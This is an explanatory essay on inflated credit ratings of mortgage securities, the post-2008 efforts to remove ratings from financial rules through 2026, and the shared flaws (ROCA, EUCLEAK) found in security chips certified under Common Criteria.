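The agency also applied its own standards leniently. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs met only the default rate it had set for AA. Allowing for both problems, the average AAA tranche had no more protection than a BBB tranche should have had. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse. An unexpected collapse could ruin a sound AAA security, but many of these securities already fell short of the agency's standard when it rated them.

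*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) also compares two departments of one agency. The ratings division, which graded new deals, made more favorable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. Griffin and Tang report that changes in the pools did not explain the gap, and that the CDOs with the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. Differences in expertise or access are unlikely explanations, because both departments worked for the same agency and graded the same deals.

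### Shopping for a grade

According to Griffin and Tang's working paper, bankers designing a CDO had free access to the rating agencies' software, so they often knew the probable rating before asking for one. If it was not good enough, they could change the sizes of the tranches. If they could not agree with the agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try a competitor.

Ratings shopping inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose a tranche does not deserve AAA, but each of three agencies has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving it that grade. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A bank that needs only one grade and can withhold the others almost triples its chance of getting AAA by asking all three agencies.

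Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches graded by only one agency, S&P in particular, were more likely to be downgraded later. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a single grade may mean that the other agencies would have been harsher. The evidence is only suggestive, because deals with one grade may have been unusual in other ways. But shopping may also have done harm that this comparison cannot detect, because an agency that expects to lose business can match its competitor's leniency, and the bank then gets several AAA grades without shopping.

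The agencies had a lot of business to lose. From 2002 to 2007, the combined annual revenue of the three largest rose from less than $3 billion to more than $6 billion, mostly from rating complex securities, according to Senator Carl Levin's 2010 opening statement, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst who wrote of one deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." The email became famous, but Griffin and Tang point out that SEC officials found only a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million they examined. The upward adjustments are better evidence of leniency than the emails.

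### What the buyers checked

The Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies and that financial institutions traded mortgage securities they had never examined. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that holding many billions of dollars of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention." The co-head of its investment bank spent almost none of his time on these securities.

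Some checks would have taken little effort. First Pacific's associate found the weak point in Fitch's model by asking a few questions on a conference call. But banks had little to gain from acting on the answers.

It is harder to say how much of this neglect was new, because the Commission's witnesses described banks in the years just before the crisis, and there is no matching record of how carefully the same banks examined securities before ratings had legal force. Investors still used some judgment of their own. They demanded higher yields on AAA structured securities than on AAA corporate bonds, so they must have suspected that the two were different, though Coval and colleagues argue that the extra yield was far too small for the risk.

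### Downgrades and forced sales

Mass downgrades began in July 2007, when Moody's and S&P lowered the ratings of hundreds of subprime securities within a few days. In one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's investigations subcommittee, concludes that the mass downgrades triggered sales of assets that had lost investment grade and helped cause the collapse of the subprime securities market.

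The cliff effect in the 2002 capital rules could force such sales. A bank whose $1 billion of AA tranches fall to BB must find another $144 million of capital to keep them. If it can sell them for 90 cents on the dollar, it loses $100 million but no longer needs capital for them. Selling therefore takes less capital, even if the bank is certain that the tranches will eventually pay in full. The sale pushes the price down further, which causes losses at other firms that record similar tranches at market prices.

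Forced selling caused only part of the fall in prices, because the downgrades also reflected real losses on mortgages. An index of 20 subprime securities from early 2007, all originally rated BBB, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Forced sales alone probably could not have pushed prices that low if the securities were going to be repaid. They could have done much more damage, relative to actual losses, to the senior tranches of ordinary mortgage pools, whose ratings could fall several steps while their expected payments barely changed.

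### Why corporate grades held up

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Bradshaw, 2021) argues that the economy crashed because of the agencies' misconduct, which regulators had made more dangerous by relying on ratings. The Inquiry Commission's much longer list of causes includes the housing bubble, weak supervision, poor risk management and excessive overnight borrowing by banks. An agency that graded every mortgage security correctly would have made the securities harder to sell, but it would not have prevented all of these problems.

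Corporate bond ratings are the main evidence against blaming the rules alone. Rules had relied on these ratings since the 1930s, and the same agencies issued them and were paid in the same way. Yet S&P's annual default studies show that well under 1% of the companies it rated BBB or higher defaulted in either 2008 or 2009. Some corporate ratings were badly wrong, including that of Lehman Brothers, which S&P still rated A when it filed for bankruptcy, but they did not fail en masse as mortgage ratings did.

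The agencies had rated companies for about a century and could study them one at a time. A company also cannot easily redesign itself to fit a grade, whereas a banker can move the boundary of a tranche until the software shows AAA. These differences suggest that hard-wiring does the most harm where a product is new, hard to assess and easy to adjust to the test.

Differences in regulation may explain part of the difference between the records of corporate and mortgage ratings. Rules on which securities an institution could buy covered both, but American bank capital weights varied with the grade only for securitizations. A corporate bond carried the same weight whether it was rated AAA or BB. An inflated grade therefore saved an American bank more capital on a mortgage tranche than on a corporate bond.

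### How wrong were the AAA grades?

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig argue in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that the top mortgage grades were not nearly as wrong as the downgrades imply. They tracked payments through 2013 on American mortgage securities that had no government agency backing. Securities first rated AAA lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them did particularly well.

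This is compatible with the Commission's 83%, because a senior tranche can fall from AAA after a small increase in risk, whether the grade is based on the probability of default, as at S&P and Fitch, or on the expected loss, as at Moody's. A loss of 2.3% is still far higher than AAA had implied. Fitch's record for AAA corporate bonds implies a 0.19% chance of default over ten years, or an expected loss of about 0.1% if half the money is recovered. But that is a long-run average, and these mortgages had just gone through a severe housing crash.

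Ospina and Uhlig's evidence concerns mortgage securities, not the CDOs that bankers built from them. The simulation by Coval and colleagues suggests that the distinction matters. When defaults doubled, the senior tranche of an ordinary pool kept almost all its value, while a AAA tranche in the CDO-squared lost half. Merrill Lynch's downgraded CDOs were built from mortgage securities. The agencies probably made their worst errors on CDOs of this kind, and their grades on ordinary senior mortgage tranches were too high by much less.

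If so, the case against the rules becomes stronger in one way. A bank that sold a senior tranche in 2008 because of a downgrade may have taken a large loss on a security that would have repaid almost in full.

### The rules and the raters

In *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom*, Raghavan (2019) looks for the cause of the failure inside the rating agencies. He compares rating analysts to psychologists who try several ways of analyzing an experiment and publish the one that works. In a simulation by the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, four ordinary choices of this kind raised the rate of false findings from a nominal 5% to 61%. A rating analyst also chooses which data to collect and which model to fit, and one who already believes that mortgages are safe can reach that conclusion without being dishonest. Raghavan does not claim to have shown that this happened.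 He argues that the problem is hard to police because investigators cannot tell a biased choice from an honest mistake afterwards.

His account fits the loosely explained adjustments that Griffin and Tang found, but it does not by itself explain why 84% of them went in the same direction. Fees are the obvious candidate. The agencies would have earned those fees without help from regulators, since many investors wanted AAA securities for their own reasons. Bank capital rules did not govern hedge funds' investments, yet two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns invested heavily in mortgage securities and collapsed in June 2007.

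Hard-wiring ratings into capital rules gave banks a reason to buy AAA tranches even when they doubted the grade, which helped spread a shared mistake to the institutions least able to absorb it. When the tranches were downgraded, many banks suddenly needed more capital at the same time. But hard-wiring cannot fairly be blamed for the assumption that house prices would keep rising, or for the agencies' failure to follow their own standards.

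Regulators also erred in basing capital rules only on the grade, and accurate grades would not have fixed this. Coval and colleagues point out that a rating measures how much a security is expected to pay, regardless of the economic conditions in which it would fail. An ordinary company can go bankrupt in a good year because of its own bad luck. In a large pool such individual misfortunes average out, so the senior tranche fails only when the whole economy is in serious trouble. The rules treated a company's bond and a senior tranche with the same grade as equally safe, although a bank holding the tranche would take its losses just when other banks were taking theirs.

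## Taking credit ratings out of the rules, 2010 to 2026

After the mass downgrades of mortgage securities, governments set out to undo rules that relied on credit ratings, which had accumulated since 1931. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA stands for credit rating agency), and G20 leaders endorsed them a month later.

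The FSB blamed much of the trouble on hard-wiring credit ratings into rules. When one rating threshold governs thousands of institutions, they tend to buy the same securities, which the FSB called herding, and a downgrade below the threshold can set off a cliff effect. The FSB also held that official use of ratings had eroded firms' own ability to judge borrowers, though its 2010 principles gave no figures for this. The FSB (2014) later explained that people had misread the use of ratings in rules as an official "seal of approval", so firms had less reason to investigate for themselves.

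Under the principles, regulators should delete ratings from their rules or replace them, but only once they have a safe substitute, and banks and investors should make their own credit assessments. The FSB did not want to abolish ratings, which spare small investors from analyzing every bond and give large ones an outside opinion to compare with their own. It suggested incentives for independent assessment, such as requiring more capital for investments that a bank had not assessed itself. It also expected banks to overrate their own assets, and told supervisors to watch for internal grades higher than the agencies'.

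### The roadmap and the 2014 review

Progress was slow, and in November 2012 the FSB set deadlines in its *Roadmap and workshop for reducing reliance on CRA ratings* (2012). National authorities were to list every reference to ratings by mid-2013, propose alternatives by mid-2014 and settle the new rules by the end of that year, so that firms could apply them by the end of 2015. Authorities had to press firms to strengthen their own analysis at the same time, because firms would not hire analysts while the rules still rewarded them for relying on ratings, and regulators could not safely remove the ratings until the analysts were in place.

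The 2014 review found that very few countries had proposed any alternative, and that most firms would probably miss the 2015 date. Every pension fund in a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used ratings, and more than 90% had formal guidelines directing them to. The funds said they lacked a suitable replacement.

The FSB also warned regulators against replacing ratings with a few new measures, because everyone would then follow those instead. Its example was credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, so their prices reflect investors' fear of default. A rule tied to swap prices could force sales more often than one tied to ratings, since swap prices move every day and agencies change ratings only occasionally.

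The FSB also had doubts about replacing ratings with banks' internal models. Basel Committee studies had found that banks' capital calculations varied widely, and that real differences in risk explained only part of the variation.

### Section 939A

The US Congress had already taken a blunter approach in July 2010, when section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered every federal agency to search its regulations, "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and substitute a standard of creditworthiness that the agency considered appropriate.

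The SEC took credit ratings out of its net capital rule, where the idea of a nationally recognized agency began in 1975. A brokerage firm may now take the small haircut on a bond if the firm itself determines, under written policies, that the bond carries a "minimal amount of credit risk". The SEC lists factors the firm may consider, including default statistics, the bond's price and "internal or external credit risk assessments". The firm can therefore still look up the Moody's grade, but it is responsible for the conclusion and may judge the bond safer or riskier than the grade implies.

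For foreign governments' debt, bank regulators turned to the OECD's Country Risk Classifications, a scale built for pricing export credit. Banks now take a country's score from this one source, which is close to the shared dependence the FSB warned about, but the FSB suggested in the same review that other countries consider using the classifications.

For tranches of mortgage pools, the US bank regulators adopted a formula in 2013. It starts with the capital a bank would need if it held the loans themselves, which is 4% for ordinary mortgages, and adds to this as loans go bad. If W is the share of loans that are seriously overdue, in foreclosure or in default,

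threshold = 4% × (1 − W) + 50% × W

A bank must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of a tranche below the threshold. Above the threshold, the requirement falls quickly to a minimum of $1.6 million per $100 million. The table applies the formula to a top tranche that starts to lose money only when losses exceed 8% of the pool.

| Share of loans seriously overdue | Risk weight | Capital for $100 million, $ million |
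|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 67% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 160% | 12.8 |

Under the formula, required capital rises gradually, whereas a downgrade from AA to BB used to multiply it by ten overnight. Bankers also cannot influence the formula by threatening to take their business elsewhere, although they can still design tranches to fit it. But the formula depends on how many loans have already gone bad. When bankers sold the mortgage pools of 2006, few of the loans were overdue, so the formula would have required the same $1.6 million as an AA grade. The agencies' forecasts of house prices were badly wrong, but the formula contains no forecast. When the formula is wrong, every American bank that uses it also makes the same mistake at the same time.

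### The European and Basel approach

The European Union kept ratings in its rules and tried to change how firms use them. Under a 2013 regulation, financial institutions must make their own credit assessments and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on an agency's rating. The regulation also committed the European Commission to try to remove all regulatory references to ratings by 1 January 2020, if it had found appropriate alternatives by then. EU bank capital rules still use ratings.

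The ban is difficult to enforce. A supervisor can check that a bank employs credit analysts and keeps their memos on file, but finding out whether a memo has ever changed a decision is much harder. If the analysts always agree with Moody's, they may have done their own analysis and reached the same conclusions, or they may have copied the ratings.

The Basel Committee reached a similar compromise when it completed Basel III, its post-crisis rulebook, in December 2017. Countries may still let banks use ratings to set risk weights, but a bank must also examine its borrowers at least once a year. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must raise the loan's risk weight by at least one step in the table, but it may never use its findings to lower the weight.

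Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a company rated A, which carries a 50% weight and needs $4 million of capital. If the bank's analysts conclude that the company deserves only BBB, the weight rises to at least 75% and the capital to at least $6 million. If they conclude that it deserves AA, the capital stays at $4 million. This restriction stops a bank from reducing its capital by judging all its borrowers safer than the agencies did. But it also means that an honest investigation can never lower the bank's capital requirement and may raise it. The bank gains from investigating only by avoiding bad loans, as it would without any rule, so the requirement to investigate depends on supervisors noticing when a bank's investigations never find a problem.

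Basel III offers a separate method to countries that forbid the use of ratings in their rules, as the United States does. The bank decides for itself whether a company is investment grade, and the company must normally also have securities listed on an exchange. The three methods give very different results for a $100 million loan.

| Company's grade | US standardized rule, $ million | Basel III with ratings, $ million | Basel III without ratings, $ million |
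|---|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| A | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| BBB | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| BB | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The American rule treats all companies alike, so it cannot inflate any company's grade. But it gives banks a reason to choose riskier loans, because a loan to a B company earns more interest than a loan to an AAA company and requires the same capital. Section 939A did not create this problem, since American risk weights for corporate loans did not vary with ratings before the crisis either. But it ruled out the most obvious fix, which was to base the weights on credit ratings.

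### Insurers and the hired modelers

Section 939A binds only federal agencies, but US states regulate insurance. Their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), also experimented with replacing ratings, and economists have studied the results.

Insurers, like banks, need more capital for riskier securities. The NAIC sorts bonds into six categories, and before 2009 the agencies' grades directly determined the category. For a security in the safest category, a life insurer needed capital equal to 0.4% of book value, the value recorded in its accounts. For one in the riskiest, it needed 30%. The mass downgrades therefore raised requirements sharply. Life insurers lobbied for relief, saying that their requirements had risen fivefold to $11 billion in the first six months of 2009, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief* (2009).

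At the end of 2009 the NAIC stopped using ratings for residential mortgage securities and hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate the loss on each one. A year later it did the same for commercial mortgage securities, with BlackRock as the modeler. Since 2016 BlackRock has done both. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, show that the NAIC changed the arithmetic along with the source of the estimates. Capital now depends roughly on

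book value − (face value − expected loss)

so that an insurer needs capital only to the extent that its accounts are more optimistic than the modeler. The table shows the result for a life insurer holding a security with a face value of $100 and an expected loss of $12, which the modeler therefore values at $88. Under the old system, if the agencies rated it B, the insurer would have needed 10% of book value.

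| Book value | Excess over $88 | New capital charge | New capital | Old capital, if rated B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $90 | $2 | 1.3% | $1.17 | $9.00 |
| $88 | none | 0.4% | $0.35 | $8.80 |

This is partly reasonable, because an insurer that has already written a security down to $88 has taken the expected loss and should not have to provide for it again. But capital is meant to cover unexpected losses. If the security in the last row loses $25 instead of $12, the insurer loses another $13 and has set aside only 35 cents of capital to cover it. Accounting rules had already forced insurers to write down most of their mortgage securities, so many were in a position like the one in the last row.

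Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the old system would have required.

Becker and colleagues tracked what insurers did with this freedom, using records of their holdings and trades from 2005 to 2015. Securities rated below BBB made up an average of 2.6% of insurers' mortgage securities from 2005 to 2008, 22% in 2009, after the downgrades, and 34% by 2015. Among insurers' other bonds, which stayed under the ratings system, the share remained about 5% throughout. In 2015, mortgage securities were about 8% of insurers' bonds but 40% of those rated below BBB.

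Most of the change came from securities that insurers already owned. Insurers kept selling other bonds after downgrades but became much less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities. The NAIC's removal of the cliff effect may have been right in 2009, because it let insurers avoid selling at depressed prices. But that benefit cannot explain why the lighter requirements also covered securities issued years later. Life insurers bought a larger share of the new commercial mortgage securities, especially the riskier ones, although the amounts were small.

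The study also shows that insurers still reacted to official categories, but to the NAIC's thresholds instead of the rating agencies'. The new charges jump at fixed cutoffs, so two securities with nearly the same estimated risk can face different charges. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security that fell just on the higher-charge side of a cutoff.

The NAIC replaced the agencies' grades with a modeler's estimates and, at the same time, set very low capital charges. The low charges probably caused most of the extra risk, and the NAIC could have set higher ones using the same estimates. The estimates were also somewhat high, averaging 86 cents on the dollar when brokers quoted about 81, partly because they left out losses on interest payments.

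PIMCO and BlackRock trade in these markets, so they might have had an interest in the results. Becker and colleagues looked for a link between each firm's estimates and its holdings and trades, and found nothing unusual. Insurers' influence over the NAIC is harder to rule out. The insurers that gained from the reform were larger and more often life insurers, as one would expect if powerful companies had shaped it. But they also owned more mortgage securities, so almost any relief would have favored them.

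The reform increased concentration by replacing several agencies' ratings with one firm's estimate as the basis for the capital required for each security. If BlackRock was too optimistic about the housing market, every insurer holding the same securities would have too little capital for them at the same time. House prices recovered in the years to 2015, so this risk was not tested.

### Ratings in private contracts

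Removing ratings from official rules would reduce reliance on them only if the rules had caused it. Bond funds are a way to check this, because a fund mostly chooses its own mandate, the part of its prospectus that describes what its managers may buy. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner report that the share of American funds whose mandates refer to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. Among funds based in Luxembourg, which sell across Europe, the share rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. Mandates of individual funds changed in the same direction, so new funds do not account for the whole increase.

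The broad measure includes phrases such as "investment grade" and "high yield", which appear in 88% of American mandates. Only 60% mention an agency or a letter grade, or otherwise refer directly to ratings. The references guide what managers buy. In funds that promised investment-grade bonds, 96% of the corporate bonds were investment grade. Managers who depart from their mandates can be sued. The brokerage firm Schwab paid $119 million to settle a suit over one of its bond funds.

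Baghai and colleagues offer three explanations. Most such funds hold corporate and municipal bonds, whose ratings came through the crisis fairly well. Funds also compete for clients by promising limits that are easy to verify, such as "nothing below BBB". Or ratings may be a convention that no fund wants to abandon alone. All three would have applied without any regulation, which supports the view that ratings draw much of their authority from shared habit. But a manager whose client mandate allows only bonds rated BBB or above still has to choose among them, so the figures do not show that funds stopped doing research.

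### The Federal Reserve in 2020

In 2010 the FSB asked central banks to reach their own credit judgments. Its 2014 review listed the United States among the countries whose central banks still used ratings as their main measure of credit risk. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Federal Reserve had to decide within weeks which companies' bonds it would buy through programs with a combined limit of $750 billion, and it used ratings to do so.

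Under the April terms in the New York Fed's *Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility* (2020), a company qualified if it had been rated at least BBB− on 22 March 2020. A company downgraded after that date needed a rating of at least BB−. Ratings also determined how much the Fed would buy per dollar of Treasury money, with $10 for investment-grade companies and $7 for lower-rated ones. Section 939A applies to regulations, whereas these were the terms of an emergency program.

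The fixed date softened the cliff effect, since a company that fell from BBB to BB in April still qualified. The Fed at first accepted only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to a client note from the law firm Covington, *Federal Reserve Bank of New York Releases Updated FAQs* (2020). It later added DBRS, Kroll and, for insurance companies, A.M. Best, but their ratings counted only if the company also had a qualifying one from the original three, according to the New York Fed's *FAQs* (2020). This restriction applied to DBRS even though the SEC had recognized it since 2003.

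In September 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Fed to accept ratings from every agency the SEC recognized, as Bond Case Briefs' *House Legislation to Require Fed Facilities Use More Ratings Firms* (2020) reported. Lawmakers wanted the Fed to use more agencies, but the bill would have left the Fed's program just as dependent on ratings.

The Fed kept the right to review any rating. Given the hurry, it is hard to see what else it could have used to sort so many companies. But ten years after the FSB's request, it still had no ready substitute for the agencies in an emergency, when a central bank's own judgment would have been most useful.

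### Insurers' private ratings

The NAIC's reform covered only mortgage securities. Ratings still determine how much capital insurers must hold against their other bonds, and since the crisis life insurers have bought many loans and bonds that never trade publicly. The ratings for these investments often appear in private letters that only the borrower and its investors see. Small agencies issue many of these letters.

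These ratings became the subject of a public dispute in 2025. In October the Bank for International Settlements warned that small agencies competing for business might grade private loans too generously. In November Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, said that insurers were engaged in "ratings agency arbitrage" and compared it to the subprime boom. NAIC analysts had earlier reassessed a sample of private ratings and found that they were, on average, more than two notches higher than the analysts' own.

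The insurers and agencies reasonably replied that private loans often give lenders stronger legal protection than public bonds do, and that a small agency specializing in them may know them better than the NAIC's staff. A gap between two ratings does not show which is right, and few of these loans have yet been through a severe recession. But outsiders usually cannot read the reports behind the ratings, so concern for reputation disciplines the agencies less than it does in the public market. An insurer that doubts a high private rating also has the same reason to keep quiet as a bank holding an AA tranche had in 2006.

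The NAIC responded by checking the rating agencies' work. Since January 2026, its securities staff have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more, and the insurer holding the security can lose the use of that rating for capital purposes.

### Mandatory self-reliance

Mollengarden argues that section 939A was the wrong remedy. Congress was concerned that people relied too much on ratings, which implies that some amount of reliance is right, but it ordered the removal of every reference to them. He compares this to fighting obesity by telling everyone to stop eating. He also criticizes the ideal behind the section, which he calls "mandatory self-reliance", the belief that a government can compel people to think independently. Sophisticated investors use ratings partly because it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat the same research,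 and removing ratings from regulations does not make that research cheaper.

Mollengarden's main example is the SEC's rule for money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt. The SEC published two proposals before settling on a version without ratings, and ratings limited what these funds could buy until the end of 2016. He expected the change to add cost and ambiguity without making investors less dependent on the agencies. The evidence from fund mandates, most of which he could not have seen in 2018, fits his prediction.

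The criticism is strongest against the hope that deletion alone would revive due diligence, since there is little evidence that it did. It is weaker against the narrower aim of removing the legal force of ratings. Insurers stopped selling off downgraded mortgage securities once a downgrade no longer raised their capital requirement, even though they could still see the ratings. A bank or brokerage firm that distrusts a rating can also act on its doubts more freely when the rating is not part of the rule. Under all the replacements, however, regulators still needed a number they could apply to thousands of firms, and most firms kept treating that number as the answer.

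### The rules in 2026

In 2026 the American bank regulators proposed to revise their capital rules in two parts, with comments due by 18 June. One proposal would put the largest banks on a new "expanded risk-based approach", which other banks could choose to adopt, and the other would revise the existing standardized rules (Federal Register, 2026). Neither can bring back credit ratings, because section 939A remains in force.

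Since January 2025 the EU has applied a version of Basel III that includes the ratings table, while keeping its ban on relying solely or mechanistically on ratings. The Basel standard still lets each country choose whether to use ratings. Rules for American insurers still use modeled losses for mortgage securities and agency ratings for most other bonds, though those ratings can now be challenged.

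## Certified security chips that shared one flaw

A credit rating is partly a forecast, so even an honest agency can be wrong. Computer chips should be easier to certify, because a laboratory can test the finished product. Since around 2000, governments have certified the security of computer products, including the small chips that hold secret keys in passports, bank cards and laptops. In 2017 and 2024, researchers found flaws in code from the German chipmaker Infineon. Laboratories had evaluated that code many times, and other companies had built it into a wide range of products.

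### Common Criteria and composite evaluation

The certificates follow an international standard called Common Criteria. A manufacturer describes its product's security goals, usually from a template for that kind of product, and pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against the description. If the product passes, a national body issues the certificate, which in Germany is the job of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Each certificate has an assurance level from 1 to 7, and higher levels require more thorough and expensive checks. A public website lists the certified products of all participating countries, with their documents. A certificate normally lasts five years, after which the site marks it as archived.

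Evaluation takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). Manufacturers therefore want to avoid paying to evaluate the same part twice. Many products consist of layers from different companies, such as a chip, an operating system and a passport application. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the chip first, and the companies that build on it reuse the result and only have to prove that they use the chip correctly (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of trust*). If the first laboratory missed a flaw, every certificate that relies on its evaluation has the same gap.

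### Weak keys in national identity cards

A chip that signs documents keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. In RSA, a common method, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. The method is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from their product. Infineon's code library chose the primes with a shortcut that gave them a pattern. Anyone with the public key could exploit the pattern to compute the private key and impersonate its owner, without touching the chip.

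Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions found the flaw in January 2017 and named it ROCA. They found it by running statistics on a large number of keys generated by smartcards, without examining the library's code. They estimated that breaking a key would cost at most $76 in rented computing for one common key length and about $40,000 for keys twice as long. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, according to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017). Infineon said that its shortcut had been officially certified and that the certification process had found no mathematical weakness, according to *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (Busvine, 2017).

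Nobody knows exactly how many devices had the flaw, because other manufacturers had put the chips inside their own products. The discoverers' paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017), estimated at least tens of millions. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) later put the number at a billion or more in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). About 800,000 of them were Estonian identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Identity documents in Slovakia, Austria, Poland, Bulgaria, Kosovo, Italy, Taiwan, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia also used the flawed chips.

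Estonians use their cards to sign documents and log in to thousands of online services. On 3 November 2017 the government suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 cards, and owners had to update them before using the cards online again. About 330,000 had done so a month later, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Infineon knew of no successful attack using ROCA, so the largest known harm in Estonia came from the suspension, which affected most cards on the same day. Forced sales after a credit downgrade spread harm in a similar way. Estonia avoided replacing the cards because they could be updated over the internet and contained more than one cryptographic library. RIA wrote that the damage would otherwise have been much more severe.

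### A flaw that passed about 80 evaluations

Thomas Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, found another flaw in Infineon's library, in a different signature method, ECDSA. The time taken by one step of the calculation depended on a secret number. An attacker who recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals could work out that number and then the private key. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of resistance to attack.

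EUCLEAK affected all YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than version 5.7. People plug in or tap these small devices to log in to websites. Roche tested only a few products but suspects that every Infineon security chip using the company's library has the flaw, possibly including chips in passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI said the German identity card was not vulnerable.

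The attack is difficult to carry out. The attacker must have the device for at least a few minutes, open its case, and use equipment that cost Roche about €10,000 at its cheapest. If the key is only a second step after a password, the attacker needs the password too. Roche still advised people to keep using affected keys, because their main purpose is to stop phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into revealing a password. An attacker also has to obtain each device separately, so the harm from EUCLEAK adds up roughly one victim at a time, and shared error is least dangerous when harm accumulates this way.

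The failure of all 80 evaluations to catch the flaw is harder to excuse. If each had had an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. So probably either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding the flaw or the evaluations were not independent. There is evidence for both. Roche believes that nobody had previously published an attack of this kind on this calculation, so even laboratories that had never worked together may have had the same blind spot. Laboratories can also reuse parts of earlier evaluations, and the same laboratory usually handles a product's later ones. Laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

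The laboratories did have one large advantage over Roche, because they could read the library's source code. But Roche's project lasted more than two years, with long pauses, and seemed to have failed in 2023. Few laboratories could spend that long on one possible weakness in one product.

### How many products rely on the same chips

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 5,394 products certified by November 2023. They searched each product's documents for other products' certificate numbers and found 2,712 references. Some pointed only to an earlier version of the same product, so they used a machine-learning classifier to separate these from references to reused parts, with an error rate of about 10%.

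A certificate's reach is the number of certified products that depend on it, directly or through other products. If a passport application refers to an operating system's certificate, and the operating system refers to a chip's, the chip has a reach of two. An Infineon chip certified in 2012 had the highest reach, with 77 other products relying on it. It contained the library with the ROCA flaw, and its certificate number also appears in Roche's inventory of Infineon chips. About a dozen components together supported at least 10% of all certified products at any given time. In November 2023, the ten products with the highest reach supported 23% of smartcards with valid certificates.

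A flaw in a high-reach product may not spread to every product that depends on it. The researchers examined 245 references to high-reach products by hand and found that in 170 of them, or 69%, the newer product used the older one as a component. They left out the largest cluster, of 707 products, because it was too big to check. Even a product that contains a flawed chip may not use the flawed function. Roche notes that large card manufacturers usually write their own cryptographic libraries instead of using the chipmaker's.

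Composite evaluation probably adds to this concentration, because it makes a certified chip cheaper to build on than an uncertified one. But parts can become just as widely shared without certificates. Research that Janovsky and colleagues cite on JavaScript, a programming language whose developers share code freely online, found that much of its software depends on the security of only dozens of packages and their maintainers. Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, would have had many customers anyway. Certification makes a difference once a part is widely used, because the public documents show which products share it.

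### Tracing the flaw

ROCA was a hard test of the public list. Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017, but the Estonian government learned of it from the researchers on 30 August. An Austrian health provider's incident report had gone to all EU members in June, but the two affected products it named did not include Estonia's card.

The *sec-certs* study tried to find the Estonian card from that report. The two products' documents referred to two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certificates were linked to those chips. Estonia's card was not among them, because the references recorded chips rather than the flawed library, and the card used that library on a different certified chip. The researchers could find the card only by starting from every chip that contained that version of the library, which required an expert to understand what the products had in common.

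The list worked better for other flaws. The discoverers of a 2019 flaw in another manufacturer's chips named one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found six with matching versions. For a 2021 flaw in Google's Titan security key, Janovsky's team took 15 minutes to repeat and extend a search that had taken the discoverers half a day to a day. A government that bought uncertified chips from several suppliers would have had no comparable public documents to search.

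### Parts with archived certificates

A certificate may also refer to one that has been archived and is no longer valid. A part with an archived certificate isn't necessarily unsafe, but nobody is still vouching for it. *Chain of trust* reports that 14 products used parts whose certificates were already archived when the products received their own. Eight certificates for versions of one network device, the KoCoBox, referred to a smartcard with an archived certificate, and the latest of them was issued almost three years after the archiving. The documents may have been out of date, or the laboratory may have overlooked the problem.

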